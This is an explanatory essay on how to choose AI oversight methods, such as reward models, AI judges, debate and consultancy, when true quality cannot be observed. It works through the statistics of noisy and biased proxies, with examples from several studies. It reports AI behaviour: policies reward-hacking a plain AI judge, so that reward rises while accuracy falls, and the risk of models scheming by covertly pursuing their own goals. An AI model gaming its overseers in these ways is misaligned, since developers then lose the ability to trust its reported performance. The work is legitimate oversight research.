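# Choosing between AI oversight methods when the true target is never observed

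## What is an oversight method, and why can its true quality not be observed?

An oversight method is any procedure that produces judgements of an AI system's output, whether to evaluate the system or to train it. Developers of large language models depend on such methods because their staff can read only a small fraction of what the models write. There are several kinds of method, and they often disagree. On open-ended work, such as research, nobody may know the correct judgements against which to check them. Developers then choose between methods using a substitute for those judgements, which can lead them to the wrong method.

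A lab may have to choose among three AI judges for long research reports when no one can say which reports are right. A JPMorganChase team faced a similar problem in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026). It wanted an AI judge to grade AI-written reports on listed companies, and its candidates were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. An expert took roughly tens of hours to grade a single report, so the team could test the judges on only 32 reports, with eight experts. GPT-5 matched the experts on 80.0% of report pairs, Gemini on 53.8% and Claude on 31.2%, and the team picked GPT-5.

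That result probably shows which judge best imitates the eight experts, but it doesn't show whether the experts preferred the better reports. The *target* is the quantity the lab cares about and cannot observe, here the true correctness of a judge's verdicts. A *proxy* is an observable score that stands in for the target, here agreement with the eight experts.

### Reward models, judges, debate and consultancy

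A reward model scores outputs to train another model, called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and the reward model learns to predict their preferences so that it can score outputs in their place, and faster than they could. Training then pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

An AI judge is a general language model with instructions to grade. When its grades train a policy, the usual name is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). For open-ended tasks the judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria that it marks as met or not met. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic: with verdicts $a_k$ (1 for met, 0 for not) and weights $w_k$, the score is

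$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

With weights 3, 2 and 1, a report that meets the first and last criteria scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Rubrics extend training beyond mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, but they make the result depend heavily on the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), earlier work on rubric rewards treats the training judge, usually a single model, as "a fixed implementation detail". Yet *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that RLHF and RLAIF remain the main way to train where nobody can check outputs directly.

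In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested a form of debate in which two debaters defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that honest argument wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) turned debate into a training game. One copy of the policy writes a solution, another copy attacks it, and a weaker judge votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

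In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Michael and colleagues made their consultant defend the wrong answer half the time to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert faces a persuasive expert who may be misleading them. In *open* consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it arrived at itself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in roughly the same position as the judge in open consultancy.

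Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, arrange these options as a ladder. On the lowest rung, the judge sees the question and a proposed answer. On the middle rung it also reads the answerer's defence, and on the top rung it reads a critic's argument as well. The same judge labels the same kind of answer on every rung, and only the material it reads changes.

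Each of these methods produces a score or a verdict, so a lab can use any of them for evaluation or training. In evaluation, the lab averages the scores over many tasks to compare systems, or uses them to pick the best of several drafts. In training, it uses the scores as rewards. This is a harder test of the method, because training pushes the policy toward outputs that the method scores too highly. Researchers call the result reward hacking.

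### Costly, late and never

"No ground truth" can mean three quite different situations, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes the target can be observed, but measuring it is slow. Given enough hours, a competent person could check a summary against the long document it summarizes, or read through a coding agent's log. Research reports are partly like this. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found that an expert needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and 90 minutes when also grading each on separate criteria. A lab in this situation can pay for some labels and has to decide how many.

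Sometimes the target can be observed later. Forecasts can be checked this way, as when Haque and colleagues scored their reports' price targets after three and six months. The same is true of fraud decisions and of many scientific hypotheses, which an experiment may eventually settle. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on automated risk decisions, recommends periodically checking the stand-in labels against real outcomes as they arrive. This works if the system under test is still in use by then, which is far from certain in AI.

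Sometimes the target can never be observed. No future event reveals the right trade-off between two values, and no expert can confirm a verdict on work that is beyond every expert. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) formalizes this situation with an unobserved ideal outcome $Y^*$ and several observed proxies $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$. The common practice of treating one $Y_j$ as $Y^*$ is brittle, because the result can depend heavily on which proxy is chosen. Causal inference has long had the same problem, since nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. Statisticians in that field use pseudo-outcomes, which are constructed labels that equal the missing quantity on average.

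A single investment report can fall under all three headings. A reader can check its figures in a few hours and its price target after six months, but may never find out whether its reasoning was sound given what was known at the time, because sound reasoning doesn't determine whether a forecast comes true.

### Why alignment research has to aim at proxies

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, has a target that is never observed. The paper concerns a plan to hand much of this research to AI agents. The plan's final product would be an estimate of the probability that the next, more capable model is not scheming, where scheming means covertly pursuing a goal of its own.

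The direct test of a new model would be to put it where it could do serious harm and watch, but nobody can do that safely. Researchers must therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, and probes of a model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge how much those results imply about the new model. This judgement has been called a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task". A task is *fuzzy* if it lacks clear criteria for success, unlike a "crisp" task such as proving a theorem, and *hard to supervise* if human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, but it is not hard to supervise because people do it well.

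Two further problems make an oversight method's quality harder to judge. Training an agent on human approval removes the faults that reviewers notice, so its remaining errors are the ones they miss. The pieces of evidence are also correlated. If ten studies each suggest that a model is safe but all rely on the same false assumption, that one error undermines all ten.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is *systematically* flawed, citing examples from the history of science such as the luminiferous aether, which physicists accepted for much of the nineteenth century on little evidence. But physicists eventually corrected this error, through the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and then special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but reply that physics could be wrong for decades without serious harm, while a wrong safety assessment might lead to the release of a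 dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. They seem right about the stakes, though their reply leaves open how often today's experts err in the same direction.

More direct evidence comes from *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), in which participants received long answers from GPT-4 and could research the claims online. Checking the claims made participants more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. The participants were not experts, however, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

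Collecting more labels reduces the effect of experts' independent errors (noise), but not of systematic errors they share (bias). Suppose each expert is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of five is then right about 84% of the time, and a larger panel does better still. But if all the experts are wrong about the same 30% of questions, a panel of any size is right 70% of the time. When the alignment team at UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, listed systematic human error among its open problems, a commenter objected that every error is systematic in a detailed enough model. The reply was to drop the assumption of unbiased human error and suppose only that people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions.

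### What a lab can look at instead

Five proxies are in practical reach, and they go wrong in different ways.

*Expert labels* suffer mainly from noise. When Hwang and colleagues had two experts compare the same computer-science reports, the experts gave the same verdict 55.0% of the time, counting a tie against a win as a disagreement. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a small test with ten pairs of AI-written reports, two experts agreed 58% of the time. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority of five on eight of the ten pairs, as expected if a majority cancels some of the individual variation. Hwang and colleagues also found that their experts consistently differed in how much weight they gave to things like citations and relevance, so even a majority verdict depends partly on whom the lab hires.

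*Similar tasks with known answers* have the opposite fault: they have little noise but possibly a lot of bias. Mathematics and programming supply thousands of cheap, certain labels. However, UK AISI worries that oversight methods may work unusually well on tasks people can easily check, so that these tasks hide the methods' failures. Elasky and colleagues, who worked on code and logic puzzles, accordingly call any transfer to fuzzier subjects a hypothesis. Even a modest change of material can alter how judges rank. In *ReportLogic* (2026), GPT-4.1 tied for best of twelve general models at matching human verdicts on research reports (68.63%) but came last on material from the question-and-answer site Quora (34.00%). Bowkis and colleagues suggest two closer stand-ins. One is finished research too recent for the model to have seen. The other is tasks that experts can check but the overseers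 cannot, which is the idea behind "sandwiching" experiments.

*Agreement between judges* is the easiest proxy to measure, and its error is mainly bias, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Hwang and colleagues ran their benchmark with several AI judges. The judges' overall scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.92 with one another, yet each judge matched the experts' preferences only 51% to 57% of the time. (A correlation and a percentage are different statistics, so the gap is only suggestive.) The same issue affects *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which compared 19 reward models and judges on research reports. Its answer key came from two other AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and human reviewers then removed the cases where they completely disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished first overall. It may be the best judge of the 19, or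 its judgments may just resemble those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and this answer key cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

*Later outcomes* are mainly noisy. In Haque and colleagues' study, GPT-5 gave the professional analysts the highest marks for quality, 2.84 on a four-point scale, against 2.31 for the best AI agent, Google's. After six months, the analysts' buy and sell recommendations had the lowest accuracy of the five sources, at 53.3%. OpenAI's agent had the highest, at 76.9%, though Google's had led at three months. Share prices move for unforeseeable reasons, so distinguishing skill from luck would take far more reports than the study had.

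The last proxy is *the behaviour of the trained policy*. A lab trains one policy with each method and compares the results. This is the most relevant evidence for a lab that wants a training signal, since Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a judge's score on a fixed test does not accurately reflect how well it trains a policy. But the policies still have to be graded, and a policy that has learned to exploit one judge's flaws may score well with a grader that shares them, so the error is mainly bias. Kenton and colleagues could detect this because they trained on mathematics and held back an answer key. Under a plain AI judge, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Without the key, a lab would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop training.

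### A correct ranking is enough

None of these proxies measures the target well, but a lab choosing between methods only needs to know which method is best.

Suppose the three judges' verdicts are correct 70%, 65% and 60% of the time. A lenient proxy that adds 15 points to each would give scores of 85%, 80% and 75%. A lab using it would still pick the best judge, because adding the same error to every score doesn't change their order. Another proxy gives scores of 68%, 70% and 62%. These are all within five points of the true values, but a lab using them would wrongly pick the second judge.

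Two quantities describe how well a proxy does this job. Write $T_i$ for the true quality of method $i$ and $P_i$ for its proxy score. *Pair accuracy* is the probability that the proxy puts two methods in their true order:

$$\Pr(P_i > P_j \mid T_i > T_j)$$

*Selection regret* is the true quality of the best available method minus that of the chosen method, $\max_i T_i - T_{\text{chosen}}$. In the example, the lab chooses the 65% judge instead of the 70% one, so its regret is five points. Ranking the two worse judges in the wrong order would have lowered pair accuracy without adding any regret.

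In practice, a measure can agree well with the target overall and still be poor at picking the best option. The clearest data are on judges that rank outputs, rather than on proxies that rank judges. Of the 19 models that Liu, Zhong and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1 was first at ordering pairs of reports (91.87% correct) but eleventh at picking the best of three (60.14%). *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar gap over 5,000 prompts with four answers each. A judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help a judge choose among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. A proxy for oversight methods can fail in the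 same way if its scores track the difficulty of the tasks but barely distinguish the methods.

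## When does an unbiased but noisy proxy rank methods correctly?

Expert labels on research reports are very noisy, but with enough of them a lab can still find the better AI judge, as long as the experts' errors are unrelated to the judges' verdicts. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

### Scores on a scale

Take judges that grade reports from 0 to 10. A report has a true quality $y$, which nobody observes, and an expert gives it the label $L = y + e$. The error $e$ may be large, but it averages zero on every report, whatever the judges said about that report. If a judge gives the score $s$, its squared error against the label is

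$$(s-L)^2 = (s-y)^2 - 2(s-y)e + e^2$$

Now average over the errors the expert might have made. The middle term disappears because $e$ averages zero, and the average of $e^2$ is the label's variance, $\sigma^2$. This leaves

$$E[(s-L)^2] = (s-y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

So the judge's expected error is its true error plus $\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ does not depend on the judge. A proxy like this is *unbiased for ranking*, meaning that its expected value equals the target plus the same constant for every method compared.

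For example, suppose the true quality is 6, judge A scores it 7, and judge B scores it 4. Their true squared errors are 1 and 4. The expert's label is equally likely to be 3 or 9, so $\sigma^2 = 9$. If the label is 3, A's squared error is 16 and B's is 1, so B looks much better. If the label is 9, their errors are 4 and 25. The average errors are 10 and 13, which differ by the true gap of 3, even though a single label produces the wrong ranking half the time.

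This depends on using squared error. Suppose the true quality is again 6, and the expert says 5 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, which still averages 6. A judge that says 6 is right, but its average absolute error against these labels is 1.5. A judge that says 5 has an average error of only 1, so it ranks higher, and collecting more labels makes this wrong ranking more certain. With squared error, the averages are 3 and 4, so the accurate judge ranks higher by 1, which is also the difference when both are scored against the true quality.

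Economists ran into this problem when forecasting volatility, the size of the swings in a share's price. Volatility can't be observed even afterwards, so they often check forecasts against the squared daily return, which is right on average but very noisy. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2004) showed that with this proxy, expected absolute error is lowest for a forecast of at most half the true variance. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (Hoga and Dimitriadis, 2021) proved that only one family of error measures, the Bregman losses, preserves the expected difference in error between two forecasts under every unbiased proxy. Squared error is in this family, and under all Bregman losses the best forecast is the mean.

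A lab still has to choose among the noise-proof measures. *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* (Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark, 2020) showed that two of them can rank the same forecasts in contradictory orders. Each measure produces the same ranking against the proxy as it would against the truth, but measures that penalise different mistakes can produce different rankings even against the truth.

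### Same items or different items

When both judges grade the same report and the expert labels it once, the cancellation is exact. Subtracting B's squared error from A's gives

$$(s_A-L)^2-(s_B-L)^2 = (s_A-y)^2-(s_B-y)^2-2(s_A-s_B)\,e$$

The $e^2$ term cancels in every report, not just on average. The remaining noise is proportional to the difference between the two judges' scores, so a report on which they agree adds neither noise nor information. Where they differ, the label favours the worse judge if it is closer to that judge's score. In the example with scores of 7 and 4, any label below 5.5, such as 3, favours the judge who gave the 4. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) derives a similar condition for volatility forecasts, whose ranking reverses when the proxy is far enough from the true value.

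If the judges grade different reports, the $e^2$ terms don't cancel. Random assignment makes them equal on average, so the comparison stays fair but becomes noisier. Without random assignment, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose judge A gets difficult reports, where the label variance is 9, and judge B gets easier ones, where it is 4. With true errors of 1 and 4 as before, their expected scores are 10 and 8, so B looks better even though A has the smaller true error.

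*Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (Lu, Chi and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to select people for whom a model's predicted treatment effect is accurate, using a noisy proxy that equals the true effect on average. Because the noise variance $\sigma^2$ differs from person to person, ranking people by squared error partly sorts them by noise. Lu, Chi and Zhang therefore estimate the variance and subtract some or all of it. A lab that compares judges on the same items does not need this correction.

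### Yes/no verdicts

Many judges only label an answer correct or incorrect. When they make mistakes, their errors can't average zero for a given true label, because the errors all go in the same direction. If the answer is correct, for example, the only possible mistake is to label it incorrect. Both the derivation and the result therefore have to change.

Let the expert be right with probability $r$ on every item, whether or not the judge is right. A judge with accuracy $a$ agrees with the expert when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected agreement is

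$$m = ar + (1-a)(1-r) = (1-r) + (2r-1)\,a$$

These labels shrink the measured differences between judges. With $r = 0.6$, a judge that is right 80% of the time agrees with the expert 56% of the time, and a judge that is right 75% of the time agrees 55% of the time. The five-point gap in accuracy is multiplied by $2r-1 = 0.2$, leaving a one-point gap in agreement. Dorner and Hardt (2024) derive the same factor in *Don't Label Twice* for classifiers tested on crowdworkers' labels. In expectation, the ranking is correct when $r$ is above one half and reversed when it is below. At one half, the labels carry no information.

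If the lab knows $r$, it can undo the compression:

$$\hat a = \frac{m-(1-r)}{2r-1}$$

This estimate is unbiased, but dividing by $2r-1$ multiplies the standard error by five and the variance by 25 when $r = 0.6$. If a judge agrees with such an expert on 56% of 1,000 items, the agreement rate has a standard error of 1.6 points. The corrected accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of about 8 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 65% to 95%.

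A more general version allows for labellers who make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the labeller accepts a correct output and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. Then

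$$\hat a = \frac{m+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In one of their examples, $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.7. True accuracies of 60% and 90% would appear as 66% and 84%, so the weaker system looks better than it is and the stronger one looks worse. How well the labels separate the two systems depends on the denominator, not on how often the labeller is right overall. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that a labeller who accepts nearly everything can look accurate when most outputs are correct. A labeller who accepts every output from an 80% accurate system is right 80% of the time, but can't tell that system from any other.

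The correction doesn't change the ranking when the same $r$ applies to both judges, because it multiplies the gap and the noise by the same factor. It matters when different experts label different judges' items. For example, a judge with 75% accuracy whose expert has $r = 0.65$ would score 57.5%, while a judge with 80% accuracy whose expert has $r = 0.6$ would score only 56%.

### How many items a comparison needs

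Getting the order right in expectation is little comfort if the lab can afford only 100 labels. Pair accuracy depends on how large the measured gap is compared with its standard error. Averages over many independent items are approximately normal, so

$$\text{pair accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{v/n}}\right)$$

where $g$ is the expected gap on the proxy, $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two judges on one item, $n$ is the number of items, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Since $\Phi(1.645) = 0.95$, a pair accuracy of 95% takes

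$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\, v}{g^2}$$

Now suppose two judges have accuracies of 80% and 75% and disagree on 15% of items. On yes/no questions, exactly one judge is right whenever they disagree, so the five-point gap means that only the better judge is right on 10% of items and only the worse judge is right on 5%. Each item scores 1 if the label matches only the better judge's answer, −1 if it matches only the worse judge's, and 0 if the judges agree. The square of this score averages 0.15, so its variance is $v = 0.15 - g^2$.

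With perfect labels, $g$ is 0.05 and $v$ is 0.1475, so the lab needs about 160 items. With an expert who is right 60% of the time, $g$ falls to 0.01 while $v$ rises only slightly, to 0.1499, so the lab needs about 4,060 items, 25 times as many.

| Expert is right | Measured gap | Items for 95% pair accuracy | Pair accuracy with 160 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | 160 | 95% |
| 90% | 4 points | 250 | 91% |
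| 80% | 3 points | 450 | 84% |
| 70% | 2 points | 1,010 | 74% |
| 60% | 1 point | 4,060 | 63% |
| 55% | 0.5 points | 16,230 | 56% |

Using a small test loses fairly little accuracy here. With 160 items and a 60% expert, the lab picks the worse judge 37% of the time and loses five points of accuracy when it does. Its expected selection regret is about 1.9 points, against 2.5 for tossing a coin. A 95% chance of ranking the judges correctly is a weaker requirement than statistical significance. For an 80% chance that a 95% confidence interval excludes zero, the lab would need nearly three times as many items as it needs for that 95% chance.

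All these figures assume that both judges score the same items. If each judge had its own random sample, the comparison would need about 376 items per judge with perfect labels, or about 26,700 labels in total from the 60% expert. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two systems' scores by twice their covariance. This helps whenever the systems tend to do badly on the same questions, which is usually the case.

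*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured how much pairing helps across more than 100,000 pairs of models. The paired variance was usually close to $a(1-a)$, the variance of one model's score on its own. This gives 0.16 for the 80% judge, close to the 0.1475 in the worked example, so a 15% disagreement rate is realistic for judges this accurate.

Wang also recommends running each model several times per question and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy had to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable when tested on separate samples of problems, and by 8 points when tested on the same problems. Using the same problems and averaging repeated answers lowered the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. This should also work for AI judges, whose verdicts often change from run to run. It also reduces the error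 from bad labels, because label noise affects the comparison only where the judges' scores differ, and averaging removes the differences due to chance.

Asking several experts about each item is usually a worse use of money. Three independent 60% experts deciding by majority are right 64.8% of the time. The lab would then need about 1,850 items, but that means 5,550 labels instead of 4,060. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for a large enough budget, one label each on more items beats any majority vote when the aim is to find the better of two classifiers. The result assumes that fresh items cost little compared with labels. That may not be true for long research reports, and it also requires that label errors don't favour the worse classifier. (A lab can save more by sending experts only the items on which the judges disagree.)

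The formula also counts only independent items, and tests often have fewer of these than they appear to. Ten claims from one report aren't independent, since an expert who misunderstands the report may get all ten wrong. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. An oversight test clustered to that degree would need nine times as many items.

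More precise labels can reduce the number needed. Hoga and Dimitriadis tested forecasts of US GDP growth, where forecasts made one quarter ahead should be more accurate than those made a year ahead. They found stronger evidence of this when they checked the forecasts against a more precise estimate of growth.

The measure closest to the goal can be too noisy to be much use. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examined 70 metrics over 262 experiments, including the "north star", the metric that the others were meant to stand in for. Only 10.4% of the variation in the north star's measured effects reflected true effects, the lowest share of all 70, while the median for the other metrics was 75.9%. If true effects and noise are both normally distributed, the north star would rank two randomly chosen experiments correctly only about 60% of the time. A lab facing that much noise might do better with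 a less noisy proxy that has some bias.

### When the errors take sides

The algebra for yes/no verdicts assumed that the expert is equally likely to be right on every item. Real experts make more mistakes on hard items, and this can reverse the ranking.

Take the same two judges, with accuracies of 80% and 75%. Suppose the 10% of items that only the better judge gets right are all hard, and the expert is right on 60% of them. The 5% that only the worse judge gets right are easy, and the expert is right on 95% of those. Each part of the gap shrinks by its own factor:

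$$0.10 \times (2 \times 0.6 - 1) - 0.05 \times (2 \times 0.95 - 1) = 0.02 - 0.045 = -0.025$$

The worse judge now leads by 2.5 points. With 160 items, the lab has a 21% chance of ordering the judges correctly. With 4,060 items, the chance falls to about 1 in 50,000, so a test large enough to overcome the errors of an expert who was only noisy makes the wrong choice almost certain here. This expert is right on about 72% of the disputed items, compared with 60% for the expert who ranked the judges correctly.

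Dorner and Hardt give the general condition. Write $d_b$ for the share of items that only the better judge gets right and $d_w$ for the share that only the worse judge gets right, with $r_b$ and $r_w$ for the expert's accuracy on each. The expected order is correct if and only if

$$(2r_b-1)\,d_b > (2r_w-1)\,d_w$$

They consider violations unusual because a better classifier will tend to fail only on the hardest items, where labels are poor anyway. If so, uneven errors help by widening the better classifier's measured lead. Swapping the two accuracies in the example turns a true lead of 5 points into a measured lead of 8. The assumption seems reasonable for ordinary classifiers, but less so for oversight. A method like debate is meant to get hard items right that a simpler judge gets wrong, and those are the items where experts struggle.

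Majority votes help only slightly here. They raise a low $r_b$ more than an $r_w$ that is already high, but it would take eleven independent experts per item to bring the better judge level with the worse one or slightly ahead.

The expert may also share one judge's mistakes. If both the expert and the worse judge trust confident prose, the expert will side with that judge where it is wrong. Even occasional errors like this can reverse the ranking. With the 10% and 5% split above, an expert who is right on 90% of the items that the worse judge wins will rank the judges in the wrong order if the expert is right on fewer than 70% of the items that the better judge wins. Shared errors are a particular worry when another AI model supplies the labels.

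*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which two AI judges reversed the ranking of two models. The models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's labels put it 12.7 points behind and the other's 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. For the first judge, the factor $q_0+q_1-1$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

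Correcting with one set of error rates for both models made the results worse, with gaps of −33.0 and −21.8 points, because dividing by a small factor magnifies any mismatch. Using separate rates for each model gave an interval from about −64 to +53 points with the first judge, which is too wide to be useful. These judges graded each model's answer separately, so they could be harsher on one model than on the other. An expert who labels each item once, without seeing either method's verdict, at least ensures that both methods are scored against the same labels.

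Independence is easy to assume without noticing. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on automatic grading, converts accuracy against machine labels into accuracy against human labels. The conversion assumes that a grader is equally likely to agree with the machine label whether or not that label is correct. This looks doubtful, because the paper lists ambiguous answers and fine differences of meaning among the main reasons human and machine labels diverge, and any grader is likely to make mistakes on those cases.

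Finally, the lab needs a value for $r$. It could measure $r$ on items with known answers, but with 200 such items the standard error would be about 3.5 points when $r$ is 0.6. For a judge with 80% accuracy, the correction triples this to about 10 points. As Choi and colleagues note, collecting more verdicts on the unlabelled items can't remove this part of the uncertainty. The labelled items must also resemble the ones the lab cares about, which is hard to arrange for tasks nobody can check.

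Otherwise the lab might infer $r$ from how often experts agree. In *The Alien Space of Science*, two experts agreed 58% of the time. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each is right 70% of the time (or 30%, which a lab would rule out), and the table gives a test size of about 1,010 items. But if each is actually right 60% of the time, a test of that size has a pair accuracy of 79% instead of 95%, and the corrected accuracy of the 80% judge is 65%. Without the assumption of independent errors, 58% agreement is compatible with any $r$ from 21% to 79%, including values below 50%, at which the experts would rank the judges backwards.

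## When does a biased proxy rank methods better than an unbiased one?

An unbiased proxy ranks methods correctly given enough data, but a lab often can't collect that much. A biased proxy with far less noise may then be more likely to rank them correctly, provided its bias doesn't favor the worse method too strongly.

A choice between two options depends only on the sign of the estimated difference, whereas statisticians usually judge an estimate by its distance from the truth. Suppose a treatment's true benefit is 1. A biased model that always estimates 4 has a squared error of 9, but it always leads to the right decision, which is to treat. An unbiased model that estimates −1 half the time and 3 the other half has a squared error of 4 and leads to the wrong decision half the time. *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (2020) gives a similar example, in which the model with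 the better effect estimates produces the worse treatment assignment. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) concludes that when data are scarce, modelling a proxy outcome may lead to better decisions than modelling the outcome of interest.

### The rule for two methods

Let $g$ be the true gap between two methods and $s_u$ the standard error of the gap that an unbiased proxy measures. A biased proxy shows an average gap of $g + d$, where $d$ is its bias on the better method minus its bias on the worse one, and its standard error is $s_b$. If the measured gaps are roughly normal, the two pair accuracies are $\Phi(g/s_u)$ and $\Phi((g+d)/s_b)$. The biased proxy therefore ranks better when

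$$\frac{g+d}{s_b} > \frac{g}{s_u}$$

Take a true gap of 3 points, and compare an unbiased proxy with two steadier ones:

| Proxy | Average gap | Standard error | Pair accuracy | With four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 3 | 6 | 69% | 84% |
| Biased, $d = -1$ | 2 | 1 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Biased, $d = -4$ | −1 | 1 | 16% | 2% |

The unbiased proxy would need 16 times as much data to pick the better method 98% of the time. A biased proxy with a standard error of 1 point beats the unbiased one whenever its average gap is above 0.5 points, so bias can shrink the true 3-point gap by almost 2.5 points before the biased proxy loses its advantage. A bias of more than 3 points reverses the order, and more data then makes the proxy more likely to pick the worse method. The expected selection regret is 0.9 points for the unbiased proxy, less than 0.1 for the biased proxy with an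 average gap of 2, and 2.5 for the one with an average gap of −1.

Bias enters the rule only as the difference between the proxy's bias for one method and its bias for the other. *The Amenability Framework* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2025) makes the same point about choosing which people should see an advertisement. Bias can even improve the ranking. If it added 3 points to the true gap above, a proxy as noisy as the unbiased one would rank the methods correctly 84% of the time instead of 69%.

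A randomized experiment by the advertising company Criteo, with nearly 14 million users, provides an example. The aim was to rank users by how much an ad raised their chance of a conversion, such as a purchase. One model estimated that effect directly from 10 million users. Another predicted only how likely each user was to convert without the ad. Used as estimates of the ad's effect, the second model's predictions were far too high on average, but they ranked users better. Their bias was largest for the users the ad affected most, which widened the gaps between users that the ranking depended on.

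For many methods at once, a similar rule uses correlations. Call the share of variation in a proxy's scores that reflects real differences its *reliability*, $R$. If everything is normally distributed and the noise is independent of the target, the biased proxy ranks better when

$$\rho > \sqrt{R_u/R_b}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between its noise-free scores and the target. (Fernández-Loría and Loría derive a special case.) The business metric described earlier, with a reliability of 0.104, is a good candidate for replacement. A proxy with the median reliability of the other metrics, 0.759, would rank experiments better if its true effects had a correlation of more than 0.37 with those on the business metric.

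### Steady proxies for choosing training data

AI developers already make this trade when they pick training data, because they can afford to try most options only on small models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text and checked how often small models ranked two collections in the same order as the largest models, which had a billion parameters. The target was the largest models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

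Small models' accuracy is a natural proxy for which collection will win, but the probability they give to the answers is steadier. On five of the ten tests, ranking by these probabilities worked better than ranking by accuracy at small scales. One of the successful scores added together the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. This score is biased as a measure of knowledge because it rises when a model gives wrong answers more probability, but it still predicted the winning collection better than accuracy did.

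*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 30 benchmarks. The ratio of the spread of models' scores on a benchmark to the noise in those scores predicted how often small models got the order right, with a correlation of 0.79, as the rule would suggest. Neither the spread nor the noise alone predicted it well. For rankings by average score over all 30 benchmarks, replacing the usual scores with ones based on the probability of the correct answer raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 77.0% to 83.7%. On one mathematics benchmark, the share rose from 51% to 90%. However, the paper defines the correct order using the same kind of score for small and large models, so some of the gain may come from an easier target. Magnusson and colleagues' evidence is cleaner because their target was always accuracy.

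### A test on 262 online experiments

The most detailed evidence comes from online A/B tests, in which a company shows a change to randomly chosen customers and compares them with the rest. The company's "north star" metric, such as long-run revenue, usually moves too slowly and noisily to decide a test, so the company uses a faster proxy. It chooses the proxy by ranking candidates on how closely the effects measured on them in past experiments followed those measured on the north star.

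This ranking is biased because the company measures both effects on the same customers. If the group that sees a change happens to include more eager shoppers, clicks and profit will both look better even if the change did nothing. The measured covariance, which describes how much the two effects move together, is therefore the covariance of the true effects plus a covariance due to shared error. Several companies have developed ways to subtract the shared error.

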